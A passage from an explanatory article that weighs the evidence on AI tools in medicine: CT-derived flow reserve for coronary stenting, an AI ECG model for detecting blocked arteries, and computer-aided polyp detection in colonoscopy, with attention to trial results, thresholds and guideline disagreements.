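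Sushentsev and colleagues propose two ways to do so. In one, the software would run in the background while doctors made their usual decisions without seeing its output. That would test its accuracy on new patients, but again nobody would go without a biopsy because of it. In the other, researchers would randomise whether the hospital team saw the software's report, and would follow the men who avoided a biopsy. Only the randomised version can show the consequences of the advice, and it would take a long time. Hamdy and colleagues still consider 15 years too short to settle the differences between ProtecT's groups, and want to follow the men to 20 years and beyond.

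## Coronary catheterisation: fewer angiograms, more stents

Fatty deposits can narrow the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. Some people never notice, while others develop angina, a chest pain that typically comes on with effort and fades with rest. Doctors call the disease stable as long as the pain follows a predictable pattern. A heart attack, by contrast, usually starts when a deposit ruptures and a clot forms on it. The muscle beyond the clot then begins to die.

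In coronary angiography, a cardiologist passes a catheter from the wrist or groin up to the heart, injects dye and films the coronary arteries with X-rays. If the film shows a narrowing worth treating, the cardiologist can often widen it with a balloon in the same session and leave a stent, a small mesh tube, to hold it open. Some patients have bypass surgery instead. Both treatments are called revascularisation.

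An angiogram can lead to treatment within minutes, so software that selects patients for angiography also influences who gets a stent. By contrast, a prostate biopsy and a prostatectomy are separate decisions, usually weeks apart.

### Computing blood flow from a scan

An angiogram shows how narrow an artery is, but not whether the narrowing leaves the heart muscle short of blood. To find out, cardiologists measure fractional flow reserve (FFR). They push a wire with a pressure sensor past the narrowing, give a drug that opens the small vessels downstream, and divide the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it. The ratio is about 1 in a healthy artery. At 0.80, the pressure is a fifth lower beyond the narrowing than before it, and cardiologists generally regard a narrowing with an FFR at or below 0.80 as flow-limiting.

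Measuring FFR helps doctors decide which narrowings to leave alone. *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology* (Bozika, Apostolos and colleagues, 2025) cites the DEFER trial, in which patients whose narrowings did not limit flow took medicines instead of having a stent. Fewer than 1% of these patients had a heart attack or died each year.

Measuring this ratio with a wire requires a catheter, but CT-derived fractional flow reserve (FFR-CT) estimates it from a CT scan of the heart that the patient has already had. In the version sold by the American company HeartFlow, a deep-learning program first traces the walls of the arteries, a step called segmentation, to build a three-dimensional model of them. A simulation then solves the equations of fluid motion to find the pressure at each point. The scan does not show how much blood enters the arteries or how strongly the small vessels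 resist it, so the software estimates resting flow from the mass of the heart muscle and resistance from the size of the arteries. It also assumes that the small vessels would respond to the drug in a typical way.

FFR-CT uses the same 0.80 cut-off as the pressure wire. This cut-off marks how much a narrowing obstructs flow. It can be mistaken for an intervention threshold, but it includes no estimate of how a stent would affect the patient.

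FFR-CT is also least reliable just below the cut-off. Bozika and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 908 narrowings, in which the software and the wire agreed on 82%. Agreement was 98% when the software's value was above 0.90, but only 46% when it was between 0.70 and 0.80. The software counts every narrowing in that band as flow-limiting, so the wire must have shown that the other 54% were not. A patient who has an angiogram because of a value of 0.76 should therefore have the wire measurement before anyone places a stent.

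### The English programme

NHS England paid for its hospitals to use HeartFlow's FFR-CT software. *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) covers 90,553 patients who had a CT scan of their coronary arteries at 27 hospitals between April 2017 and December 2020. It compares 35,688 patients scanned before FFR-CT was available at their hospital with 54,865 scanned afterwards. Doctors in the later period sent 7,863 scans for analysis, about one in seven, but the comparison includes everyone scanned, so the doctors' choice of whom to test cannot distort it.

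The table gives the study's counts as events per 1,000 patients within two years of the scan. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, adjusted for differences in age and illness. A ratio of 0.93 means the rate was 7% lower once the software was available.

| Outcome | Before, per 1,000 | After, per 1,000 | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any invasive angiogram | 160 | 149 | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |
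| Angiogram without revascularisation | 87 | 73 | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) |
| Stenting | 54 | 58 | 1.09 (1.03–1.15) |
| Bypass surgery | 19 | 19 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Heart attack | 12 | 13 | 1.18 (1.05–1.34) |
| Death from any cause | 32 | 29 | 1.00 (0.93–1.08) |

For every 1,000 people scanned, doctors did about 11 fewer angiograms but gave stents to about 4 more people. Angiograms that led to no treatment fell by 14 per 1,000. Patients also had about 22 fewer non-invasive heart tests per 1,000, not counting FFR-CT itself, which needs no extra visit.

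The heart attack figures are harder to interpret. The raw counts differ by about one per 1,000, while the adjusted ratio implies a difference of about two per 1,000. When Fairbairn and colleagues matched each of 30,665 patients from the earlier period with a similar patient from the later one, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because matching discarded almost a third of the patients, which made a real difference harder to detect.

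Stenting can itself cause a heart attack, for example when debris blocks a smaller vessel. Fairbairn and colleagues note that PRECISE, a randomised trial of a strategy using FFR-CT, also recorded more heart attacks, which its researchers attributed to procedures. The English hospital codes did not distinguish types of heart attack, so the study cannot show whether procedures caused the extra heart attacks in England. The pandemic is another possible cause, since the later group lived through more of it.

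Before-and-after studies are generally weakened by other changes over the same period, such as the pandemic. Angiography rates in England were also already falling before FFR-CT arrived. A comparison with hospitals that did not have the software during the same years would have helped to separate its effect from that trend. Randomised trials have also found fewer angiograms with FFR-CT, which makes it more likely that the software caused at least part of the fall. Some of the study's authors work for HeartFlow, which supplied the FFR-CT results.

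Fairbairn and colleagues count it as an improvement that the share of angiograms leading to revascularisation rose, from about 46% to 51% by their counts of patients. The share would have reached about 49% if angiograms had fallen and the number of treatments had stayed the same. The rest of the rise came from treating more people. Like the biopsy ratios for prostate cancer, this measure improves whenever doctors treat more of the people they examine, whether or not those people benefit.

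### What stents do for stable disease

Whether four more people with stents per 1,000 is an improvement depends on what stents do for stable disease. The largest trial to compare invasive and conservative care is ISCHEMIA. David Maron, Judith Hochman and colleagues recruited 5,179 patients whose stress tests had shown that a moderate or large part of the heart muscle was short of blood, and published the main results in 2020.

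The researchers randomly assigned half of these patients to medicines plus an angiogram, followed by a stent or bypass where possible. The other half started on medicines alone and were to have an angiogram only if these failed, so the trial, like ProtecT, tested waiting with the option to intervene later. About four in five patients in the invasive group had a stent or bypass, compared with about one in five in the conservative group.

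Over a median of 3.2 years, 145 patients in the invasive group and 144 in the conservative group died. Heart attacks occurred in 210 and 233 patients respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain. The heart attack totals were similar because the invasive group had about three times as many heart attacks caused by procedures, but about a third fewer that were not.

Hochman and colleagues reported a longer follow-up in 2022, with a median of 5.7 years. They estimated that 12.7% of the invasive group and 13.4% of the conservative group had died by seven years. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were less common in the invasive group (6.4% against 8.6%), but deaths from other causes were more common (5.6% against 4.4%). The difference in cardiovascular deaths could mean that revascularisation saves some people from dying of heart disease. However, there is no obvious reason why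 revascularisation should cause other deaths, so the difference in those may be due to chance, and the difference in cardiovascular deaths may be too.

The clearest benefit was relief from angina. Among patients who had angina at least once a week at the start, half of the invasive group were free of it after a year, compared with a fifth of the conservative group. About a third of participants had had no angina in the month before the trial, and they gained almost nothing. Patients knew which treatment they had received, and this can exaggerate differences in reported pain. But in the British trial ORBITA-2 (2023), where half of the 301 patients had a sham procedure, those with real stents had less angina.

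ISCHEMIA does not apply to everyone with narrowed arteries. It excluded people with:

- a recent heart attack or unstable angina
- a severe narrowing of the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart
- a badly weakened heart
- angina that remained unacceptable despite medicines

Patients with severe kidney disease took part in a separate trial. Advice to avoid an angiogram because "stents don't prolong life" would be wrong for many of these people. A CT scan can detect a left main narrowing, which is one good reason to have the scan before choosing conservative management.

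For most other patients with stable disease, the decision depends on symptoms. Fairbairn and colleagues accept that more stenting is unlikely to have affected mortality. Their study counted procedures and heart attacks but did not measure angina, and relieving angina is the main benefit the extra stents could have brought. The increase in stenting may have been worthwhile if the extra patients had severe angina despite medicines, but it was probably overtreatment if they had few symptoms.

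### A good predictor of the wrong thing

In the English study, patients with lower FFR-CT values had worse outcomes. Of the 4,390 patients with a value of 0.80 or below, 3.1% had a heart attack within two years, compared with 0.7% of the 2,701 patients with a higher value. Deaths from cardiovascular disease were also more common, at 0.8% against 0.3%. These figures show the patients' risk, but not whether stents would reduce it.

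The two can differ because a stent opens one stretch of artery. People with a flow-limiting narrowing tend to have deposits elsewhere too, and many heart attacks begin at deposits that had not restricted flow. A narrowing can therefore be a reliable sign that someone is likely to have a heart attack without being where it will happen. Medicines such as statins act on all the arteries.

Greater accuracy would not solve this problem. A version of FFR-CT that always agreed with the wire would spare more people a pointless angiogram and prevent some stents for narrowings that do not limit flow. It would also correctly identify many people like those in ISCHEMIA, whose heart muscle was short of blood but who did not live longer with revascularisation. If their doctors treated every positive result as a reason for a stent, they would place many stents that did not prolong life.

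The English results fit this account. Before FFR-CT, a doctor who saw a doubtful narrowing on a scan might have ordered an angiogram, and the cardiologist might then have left the artery alone. With the software, most patients with high values don't go on to an angiogram. The others have a value indicating that the narrowing limits blood flow, which makes a stent more likely. The study cannot prove that doctors reasoned this way, but it would explain why angiograms fell while stenting rose.

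Doctors did not always follow the cut-off. Only 55% of the patients with a value of 0.80 or below had an angiogram within two years, and 33% had revascularisation. Fairbairn and colleagues defend this restraint, pointing out that doctors should also consider the size and location of the vessel and whether medicines have already relieved the symptoms. Of the patients with a value above 0.80, 11% still had an angiogram and 3% had revascularisation.

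The software's advice is better supported when it advises against a procedure. Values well above 0.80 agree closely with pressure-wire measurements, the DEFER trial supports leaving such narrowings alone, and few of the English patients with high values came to harm. A low value is a reason to ask how much angina interferes with the patient's daily life and whether medicines have been tried adequately. A patient with no symptoms and no high-risk narrowing, such as one in the left main artery, has little to gain from a procedure.

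More scanning does not necessarily help either. The TARGET-CTCA trial recruited people with chest pain after doctors had ruled out a heart attack. Using routine CT angiography to guide their care did not reduce later heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths (American College of Cardiology, *AIR-STEMI, PRESC1SE-MI and TARGET CTA Highlight Critical Care Cardiology Science*, 2026).

Computed flow values can also reduce stenting, if doctors would otherwise stent nearly every narrowing. AIR-STEMI enrolled 1,823 patients who had just had a heart attack. Cardiologists had already opened the artery responsible, but other coronary arteries were narrowed. In one group, they chose which of the remaining narrowings to treat by their appearance on the angiogram. In the other, they used FFR values that software calculated from the angiogram images, and left alone any narrowing with a value above 0.80.

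Doctors stented 94.9% of these other arteries in the first group and 51.9% in the second, according to Milwaukee Sun's *AIR-STEMI Trial Shows Physiology-guided Complete Revascularisation Reduced Cardiovascular Events* (2026), a press release from a stent manufacturer. After about 18 months, 13.7% of the first group and 8.9% of the second had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed another revascularisation because of poor blood flow. The cut-off was the same as in England, but the doctors usually stented almost every visible narrowing. A tool's effect on the number of procedures therefore depends on what doctors would have done without it.

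The calculation does not always need a pressure wire as a check. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC.26* (2026) reports on ALL-RISE, a randomised trial that compared the wire with FFRangio, an AI-assisted method that also works from angiogram images. Within a year, 6.9% of patients in the FFRangio group had one of the trial's main adverse outcomes, compared with 7.1% in the wire group. This supports replacing the wire with software once an angiogram is under way, but it does not show that patients with stable disease needed the angiogram.

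### When the artery is blocked

The case for waiting does not apply when a clot has completely blocked a coronary artery. The heart muscle beyond the blockage is dying, so cardiologists try to open the artery at once, usually with a stent. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) notes that delays of more than 90 minutes are associated with three times the death rate.

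Paramedics and emergency doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for a blocked artery. The standard sign is a rise in one part of the trace, the ST segment. A heart attack with this sign is called a STEMI. When doctors suspect one, they activate the catheter laboratory, calling in a team to do an emergency angiogram, often at night.

The ST segment can rise without a blocked artery, because of a thickened heart muscle or after a cardiac arrest. Doctors may then call in the catheterisation team needlessly, which is an error of commission. The ST segment can also stay flat when an artery is blocked, and missing that blockage is an error of omission. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, cite research in which about a quarter of patients with a heart attack but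 no ST elevation had a complete blockage.

Queen of Hearts is an AI model meant to reduce both. The Slovak company Powerful Medical trained it on more than 18,000 ECGs, using angiogram results to identify which patients had a blocked artery. It produces a score from 0 to 1, and the usual cut-off for a blockage is 0.5. It can also read a phone photo of a paper ECG.

*AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations*, by Herman, Mumma and colleagues, applied the model to the records of 1,032 patients for whom three American hospitals had activated the catheter laboratory. Of these, 601 had a STEMI and 431 did not. From the first ECG, the model identified 553 of the 601 (92%), compared with 427 (71%) for standard triage. It raised a false alarm in 34 of the other 431 (7.9%), compared with 180 (41.8%) for standard triage.

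The published figures are not fully consistent. Herman and colleagues also report a specificity of 81%, which would mean false alarms in 19% of the patients without a STEMI, not 7.9%. They calculate the specificity from 531 such patients, although the registry had only 431. Robert Herman, the lead author, is Powerful Medical's chief medical officer and a shareholder, as Lindow and colleagues disclose. The model probably did better than standard triage on these ECGs, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

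*An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller advantage in 304 activations at one hospital in Houston. The model recognised 86 of 118 false alarms (73%) and 166 of 186 blocked arteries (89%). It recognised 15 of the 17 false alarms caused by thickened heart muscle, but only 9 of the 16 that followed a cardiac arrest. Some patients probably appear in both this study and the registry, because CRTonline (2025) lists the Houston hospital among the registry's three sites and the dates overlap. The study is therefore not fully independent support for the registry.

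### Standing down the team

By the registry's most favourable figures, a hospital that used the model to cancel activations would have cancelled 397 needless ones and 48 for people having a STEMI. The break-even threshold is 48/445, or about 11%. In Houston, using the model would have cancelled 86 needless activations and 20 for people with a blocked artery, which gives a threshold of 20/106, or 19%. Cancelling on the model's advice makes sense only for someone who would forgo an emergency angiogram at risks this high.

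Few people should accept that risk. Suppose a delay of several hours harms a patient with a blocked artery 30 times as much as a needless emergency angiogram harms a patient without one. The intervention threshold is then 1/31, or about 3%. The ratio is debatable, but it would have to fall to about 8 for the registry's 11% to be acceptable, and to about 4 for Houston's 19%.

The comparison with standard triage can obscure this. Doctors recognised only 71% of the STEMIs from the first ECG, but they eventually activated the laboratory for all 601 patients. The registry includes only patients for whom they did so. Symptoms, later ECGs or other tests may have persuaded them. If the software had been able to veto their decisions, it would have denied emergency treatment to 48 people who received it.

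A registry of activated patients also leaves out everyone for whom nobody called the team. Some of them had a blocked artery that both the doctors and the standard criteria missed. Many more had chest pain from other causes, and the model might have raised false alarms for them. The registry therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the model or routine care would err among everyone who arrives with chest pain. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about their own data and warn against comparing the model's sensitivity with that of routine care.

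Studies of other groups of patients show weaker results. Alves, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested the model on 812 patients admitted to a Portuguese hospital with a heart attack, 679 of whom had a blocked artery. It detected 58.9% of the blockages, about the same as experienced cardiologists (59.8%). It correctly ruled out a blockage in 85.7% of the patients without one, slightly fewer than the cardiologists did (90.2%).

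Lindow and colleagues applied the model to ECGs from 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Of these, 467 had a blocked artery. The model detected 243 of them (52%), more than twice as many as the standard criteria did, and about half of its alarms were correct. The test was unusually hard because ambulance crews had already taken the most obvious cases straight to specialist care.

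The table shows what a negative result would have meant in each study.

| Study | Patients | With a STEMI or blocked artery | Missed by the model | Of patients with a negative result, share who had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | 1,032 | 601 | 48 | 11% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 304 | 186 | 20 | 19% |
| Alves and colleagues | 812 | 679 | 279 | 71% |
| Lindow and colleagues | 24,511 | 467 | 224 | 0.9% |

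The last column runs from 0.9% to 71% mainly because the groups differ in how many people had a blocked artery before the test. The Swedish figure is low partly because the risk before the test was only 1.9%, and a negative result only halved it. A doctor with strong reasons to suspect a blocked artery should not cancel an angiogram because of a negative result from a model that performs well in the general emergency department.

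Lowering the cut-off would help only a little. If Lindow and colleagues had lowered it from 0.5 to 0.05, the model would have found 57 more blocked arteries and raised 581 more false alarms. It would still have missed 167 of the 467 blocked arteries, presumably because some blockages barely change a single ECG.

The model is more useful as a reason to act sooner than as a reason to wait, because a negative result can add to a delay that is already too long. In Sweden, only 21 of the 243 patients whose blockage it detected had an angiogram within 90 minutes. Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, studied patients at an American hospital whose doctors already suspected a blocked artery. The model detected, with high confidence, 49 of the 74 blockages that did not meet the standard ECG criteria. Many of these patients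 had waited hours for treatment. An alarm can prompt a cardiologist to look again, though it can also lead to some needless angiograms.

### Cancelled alerts

Herrera and Feu (2026), in *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts*, studied a regional network in Spain where cardiologists reviewed suspected STEMIs remotely. The cardiologists cancelled 665 of 2,259 alerts (29.4%). Later angiography showed a blocked artery in 28 of those 665 patients (4.2%).

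Most of the 28 patients had only slight ST elevation, and a quarter had ST depression, the opposite of the usual sign. Three of the 28 died in hospital (10.7%), compared with 7.7% of the other patients with cancelled alerts. With so few deaths, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The cardiologists' error rate was well below the 11% and 19% calculated for the model in the American studies, but the comparison is not fair because the Spanish patients were different and the cardiologists could consider more than a single ECG. The study suggests that an experienced person who reviews the whole case can cancel many alerts with few misses. Still, a miss rate of 4% is not negligible, since it exceeds the 3% threshold in the hypothetical example. Practice also varies widely, and *Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts* cites cancellation rates elsewhere from 7.6% to more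 than 50%.

In Houston, cardiologists cancelled only five of the 304 activations. Blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, ruled out a blocked artery in four of the five patients. A delayed angiogram showed a blocked artery in the fifth.

Staff should therefore watch the patient closely after an alert is cancelled. They can repeat the ECG within minutes, measure troponin again, and use ultrasound to see whether part of the heart has stopped moving properly. They should recall the team if the pain persists or any of these tests suggests a blockage. With stable angina, a doctor can reasonably review the decision after some weeks on medicines, but here a review the next morning may come too late.

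### Trials in the emergency department

Testing the model on old ECGs cannot show whether patients fare better when doctors see its output. The randomised ARISE trial tested a different AI system for reading ECGs in an emergency department. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports a median time from arrival to treatment of 82 minutes with the AI and 96 minutes without it. The trial compared groups of only 77 and 68 patients at a single hospital, and the researchers did not keep every patient in their assigned group for the analysis, which may have favoured the AI.

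The most important test of Queen of Hearts is DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish trial at 18 hospitals. It compares the usual approach, based on ST elevation, with one in which doctors look for a blocked artery using clinical judgement, AI-assisted ECGs and bedside ultrasound. The researchers randomised the cardiologists rather than the patients, so each patient's care depends on the team on duty. *A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes the main outcome as death or readmission for any reason within a year.

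Those one-year results were due in 2026, according to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, but the findings published so far concern shorter-term or diagnostic outcomes. PMcardio (2025), the brand under which Powerful Medical sells Queen of Hearts, announced that patients in the AI-assisted group were treated up to five hours sooner and had better short-term outcomes. Five hours is the best case, and the announcement gives neither a typical time saving nor the number of deaths.

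*The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reported on the 4,089 participants without clear ST elevation. The new approach detected 63.7% of their blocked arteries, compared with 7.1% for the existing criteria for a high-risk heart attack without ST elevation. It correctly ruled out a blockage in 79.9% of patients without one, compared with 96.4% for the existing criteria. The new approach would therefore lead to urgent angiograms for more patients with a blocked artery, but also for more patients without a blockage.

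If the one-year results show fewer deaths and readmissions, the extra angiograms will have been worthwhile. But the results won't show how much of the benefit came from the AI, because doctors in the same group also used ultrasound and a broader definition of a blocked artery. They also won't show that it is safe to cancel an angiogram on the model's advice, because doctors in the trial use the model to help find blocked arteries that the usual criteria miss.

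## Colonoscopy: AI that finds more polyps to remove

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Most bowel cancers start as polyps, though very few polyps become cancers. The endoscopist can't tell for certain by looking which ones will, so they usually remove every polyp during the procedure and send it to a pathologist.

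During a colonoscopy, software affects how many growths the endoscopist removes and how soon the patient has to come back, whereas in the prostate and heart cases it helped doctors decide who should have a procedure.

A polyp's cancer risk depends on its type and size. Adenomas can become cancer, and so can sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and hard to see. Hyperplastic polyps are generally harmless. An adenoma counts as advanced if it measures at least 10 millimetres or its cells look highly abnormal. A clinical expert told the committee behind NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres develop into cancer. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that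 endoscopists have to remove more than 2,000 polyps of 5 millimetres or less to prevent one cancer.

### A box and a label

Detection software analyses the camera's video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Characterisation software then estimates what kind of polyp it is. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2025), GI Genius, sold by Medtronic, displays "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction" beside the polyp, and Fujifilm's CAD EYE displays "neoplastic" (able to become cancer) or "hyperplastic".

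Software that finds more polyps leads to more removals, because an endoscopist will normally remove a real polyp that the software has drawn a box around. The box is not advice to remove anything, and the endoscopist can ignore one drawn around a fold or a bubble. A label could reduce removals, because an endoscopist who trusts "non-adenoma" might leave the polyp in place.

### What endoscopists find with the box

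*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials of detection software, covering 36,201 colonoscopies. The table restates its main results per 100 colonoscopies. The differences are weighted averages across the trials, so they do not exactly match the gap between the two columns.

| Per 100 colonoscopies | Without software | With software | Pooled difference (95% interval) |
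|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7 | 44.7 | 21% more (15% to 28%) |
| Adenomas found | 78 | 98 | 22 more (16 to 28) |
| Patients with at least one advanced growth | 11.5 | 12.7 | 16% more (2% to 32%) |
| Advanced growths found | 15 | 16 | 1 more (1 fewer to 2 more) |

Per 100 colonoscopies, endoscopists using the software also removed almost 20 extra polyps that could not have become cancer, roughly one for every extra adenoma. It is unclear whether they found more of the advanced growths that matter most.

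The software helps endoscopists find adenomas they would otherwise miss. Some trials examined each patient twice in a row to see what the endoscopist had missed the first time. In these trials, the software cut the share of missed adenomas from 35% to 16%, according to *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE).

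Most of the extra polyps the software finds are tiny, however. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pooled 13 trials that counted polyps by size. The software modestly increased the number of polyps found that were 5 millimetres or smaller, although the increase varied widely between trials. It made almost no difference to the number of larger polyps found.

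The gain also depends on how good the endoscopists already are. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 people at four Taiwanese hospitals that were already finding adenomas in more than half of their screening patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed. Less experienced endoscopists improved more, from 47.9% to 58.0%. Removals of harmless polyps did not clearly rise, unlike in the pooled trials, so careful endoscopists may be able to avoid some of these removals.

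### From polyps to cancers

The usual argument for detection software is that it should prevent bowel cancers if it raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with high rates get fewer bowel cancers afterwards. Hsu and colleagues cite a 3% lower risk for each percentage point increase in the rate.

Clinical experts advising NICE doubted that a higher detection rate achieved with AI would mean fewer cancers. The studies linking detection rates to cancer predate AI, and the endoscopists with high rates probably had better technique, exposing more of the bowel and so seeing more polyps of every kind, including dangerous ones. Software can only mark what is already on the screen. If it mostly adds tiny adenomas that an expert would have overlooked, the detection rate can rise a lot without much effect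 on cancer.

No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether using AI during colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, so the guideline panels of 2025 relied on a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 in screening programmes over ten years. In the simulation, using the software reduced bowel cancers from 82 to 71 per 10,000 people and deaths from bowel cancer from 15 to 13. It also put 635 more people per 10,000 under surveillance, meaning repeat colonoscopies to look for new polyps. Rates of bleeding and bowel perforation did not differ.

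That is about 58 extra people under surveillance for each cancer avoided, and more than 300 for each death avoided. The benefit is less well supported than the increase in surveillance. The modellers took the link between adenoma detection and cancer from an observational study. NICE's experts question that link, and the 11 avoided cancers are not separate evidence for it because the model assumes it. If the link is weaker for adenomas found by software, the benefit shrinks and most of the surveillance remains. However, a small adenoma usually takes many years to become a cancer, so a ten-year simulation could miss some of the benefit.

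Surveillance increases because guidelines base follow-up on the number of polyps as well as their size. In Britain, someone with five or more polyps that could become cancer is classed as high risk, even if all of them are small. A patient can therefore move into the high-risk group because the software found a fifth such polyp.

Hsu and colleagues saw a similar effect. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of the patients examined with the software were due back in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of those examined without it. Among patients who came after a positive stool test for blood, the figures were 13.2% and 7.3%. But under European guidelines, the share due back after three years was nearly the same with and without the software (18.4% and 17.9%). Some of the burden therefore comes from the follow-up rules, which medical societies could change without changing the software.

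### Why the guideline panels disagreed

In 2025 a BMJ Rapid Recommendations panel suggested not using detection software routinely. The ESGE's own panel, given the same evidence, recommended the software for people having a screening or surveillance colonoscopy. Both recommendations were weak, a term guideline writers use when benefits and harms are closely balanced or the evidence is poor.

The ESGE's vote was 13 to 6. Members with financial ties to the software's makers could not take part. Unusually, the society published both of the statements its members chose between. The statement in favour gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer and death than to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The statement against gave more weight to avoiding those burdens, and stressed that they were likely whereas the benefits were uncertain.

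So the two sides disagreed about how many people should undergo extra surveillance to avoid one cancer, and how far to discount a benefit that nobody has yet observed. Someone who trusts the simulation has to accept 58 people under surveillance per cancer avoided. Someone who thinks the simulated benefit is as likely to be zero as real has to accept about 115, and neither number is absurd. Each panel also claimed to know what most well-informed patients would choose, but the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software, and both panels had to guess.

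The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) guideline *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against the technology, citing very low certainty about its effect on cancer and deaths. Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) reports that the association also considered the benefits and harms too closely balanced. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the guideline, was confident that AI would lead to more polyp removals and more colonoscopies but less sure that it would reduce cancer, according to Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* (2025).

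The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a weak recommendation in either direction leaves the choice to the patient and the doctor. But this only helps if someone asks the patient, and a hospital that runs the software during every colonoscopy has already made the choice without asking.

### Newer evidence

In March 2026, NICE said English hospitals could use six detection products for the next four years while the manufacturers collect more evidence, including on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy. NICE's committee accepted that the products find more adenomas but was unsure whether they find more of the dangerous ones. The external assessors who modelled the costs for NICE estimated that each product has about a 50% chance of being cost-effective. That estimate may be too high, because their model did not fully count the extra surveillance.

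Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) published the review behind that decision, *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, in June. They found no data on later bowel cancers or deaths for any of the products. According to the experts who advised NICE, one study is already collecting such data, but the main argument of 2025 will remain unresolved until that study or a similar one reports results.

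The newer trials slightly weaken the case for using the software in hospitals with skilled endoscopists. Besides the Taiwanese trial, *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports one with 1,399 participants in which the software made no difference to adenoma detection (54.7% with it and 53.9% without). Endoscopists found advanced adenomas in 5.5% of patients with the software and 7.6% without, which could easily be chance. They found sessile serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with the software and 6.0% without. That increase could matter, because these lesions can become cancer and are easy to miss, but Hsu and colleagues found no such increase.

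Endoscopists who get used to the AI may also become worse at finding polyps without it. NICE's committee heard of studies abroad in which detection fell below its original level after the AI was switched off. The committee thought other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the drop.

### When to leave a polyp alone

Endoscopists who find more tiny polyps could limit the consequences by leaving the harmless ones in place. The ESGE already accepts this for polyps of up to 5 millimetres in the rectum and the sigmoid colon, the last stretch of the bowel, provided the endoscopist is highly confident that they are not adenomas. A less radical alternative is to remove a tiny polyp without sending it to the laboratory, which saves money but still puts the patient through the removal.

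Professional societies have set accuracy standards for leaving polyps in place. The ESGE asks that the endoscopist or software recognise at least 90% of adenomas (sensitivity) and correctly label at least 80% of harmless polyps (specificity). The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy asks instead for a negative predictive value of at least 90%, which means that no more than one in ten polyps labelled harmless may be an adenoma.

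Under the threshold formula, a 10% limit implies that leaving one adenoma is as bad as removing nine harmless polyps, which is a cautious standard. If one tiny adenoma in 500 would ever become a cancer, the limit implies that one cancer is as bad as 4,500 needless removals. That number would be higher still after allowing for the chance that a later colonoscopy would find the adenoma in time.

Lagström and colleagues tested GI Genius in Denmark and compared their results with earlier studies of tiny polyps, some of which are shown here.

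| Software | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndoBRAIN, assisting endoscopists | 90.4% | 85.9% | 92.8% |
| CAD EYE alone | 81.9% | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| GI Genius alone, earlier study | 82% | 93.2% | 97.6% |
| GI Genius alone, Denmark | 93% | 33% | 74% |

Only EndoBRAIN met both standards. In Denmark, GI Genius labelled 31 of 184 polyps "non-adenoma", but eight of them were adenomas. It also labelled 46 of the 69 harmless polyps "adenoma", so it would have spared patients few removals even if endoscopists had followed its labels.

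As with the ECG model for heart attacks, the negative predictive value depends partly on the patients, here on what share of their polyps are adenomas. That share was 62.5% in the Danish study, whereas the earlier GI Genius results imply about 11%. At the Danish share, software that exactly met the European standard would have a negative predictive value of 83% and fail the American standard.

The larger share of adenomas does not explain why specificity fell from 93% to 33%. Lagström and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have mistaken some tiny adenomas for normal tissue, which would make correct labels look wrong, but they doubt this accounts for the whole difference.

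### Endoscopists with and without the label

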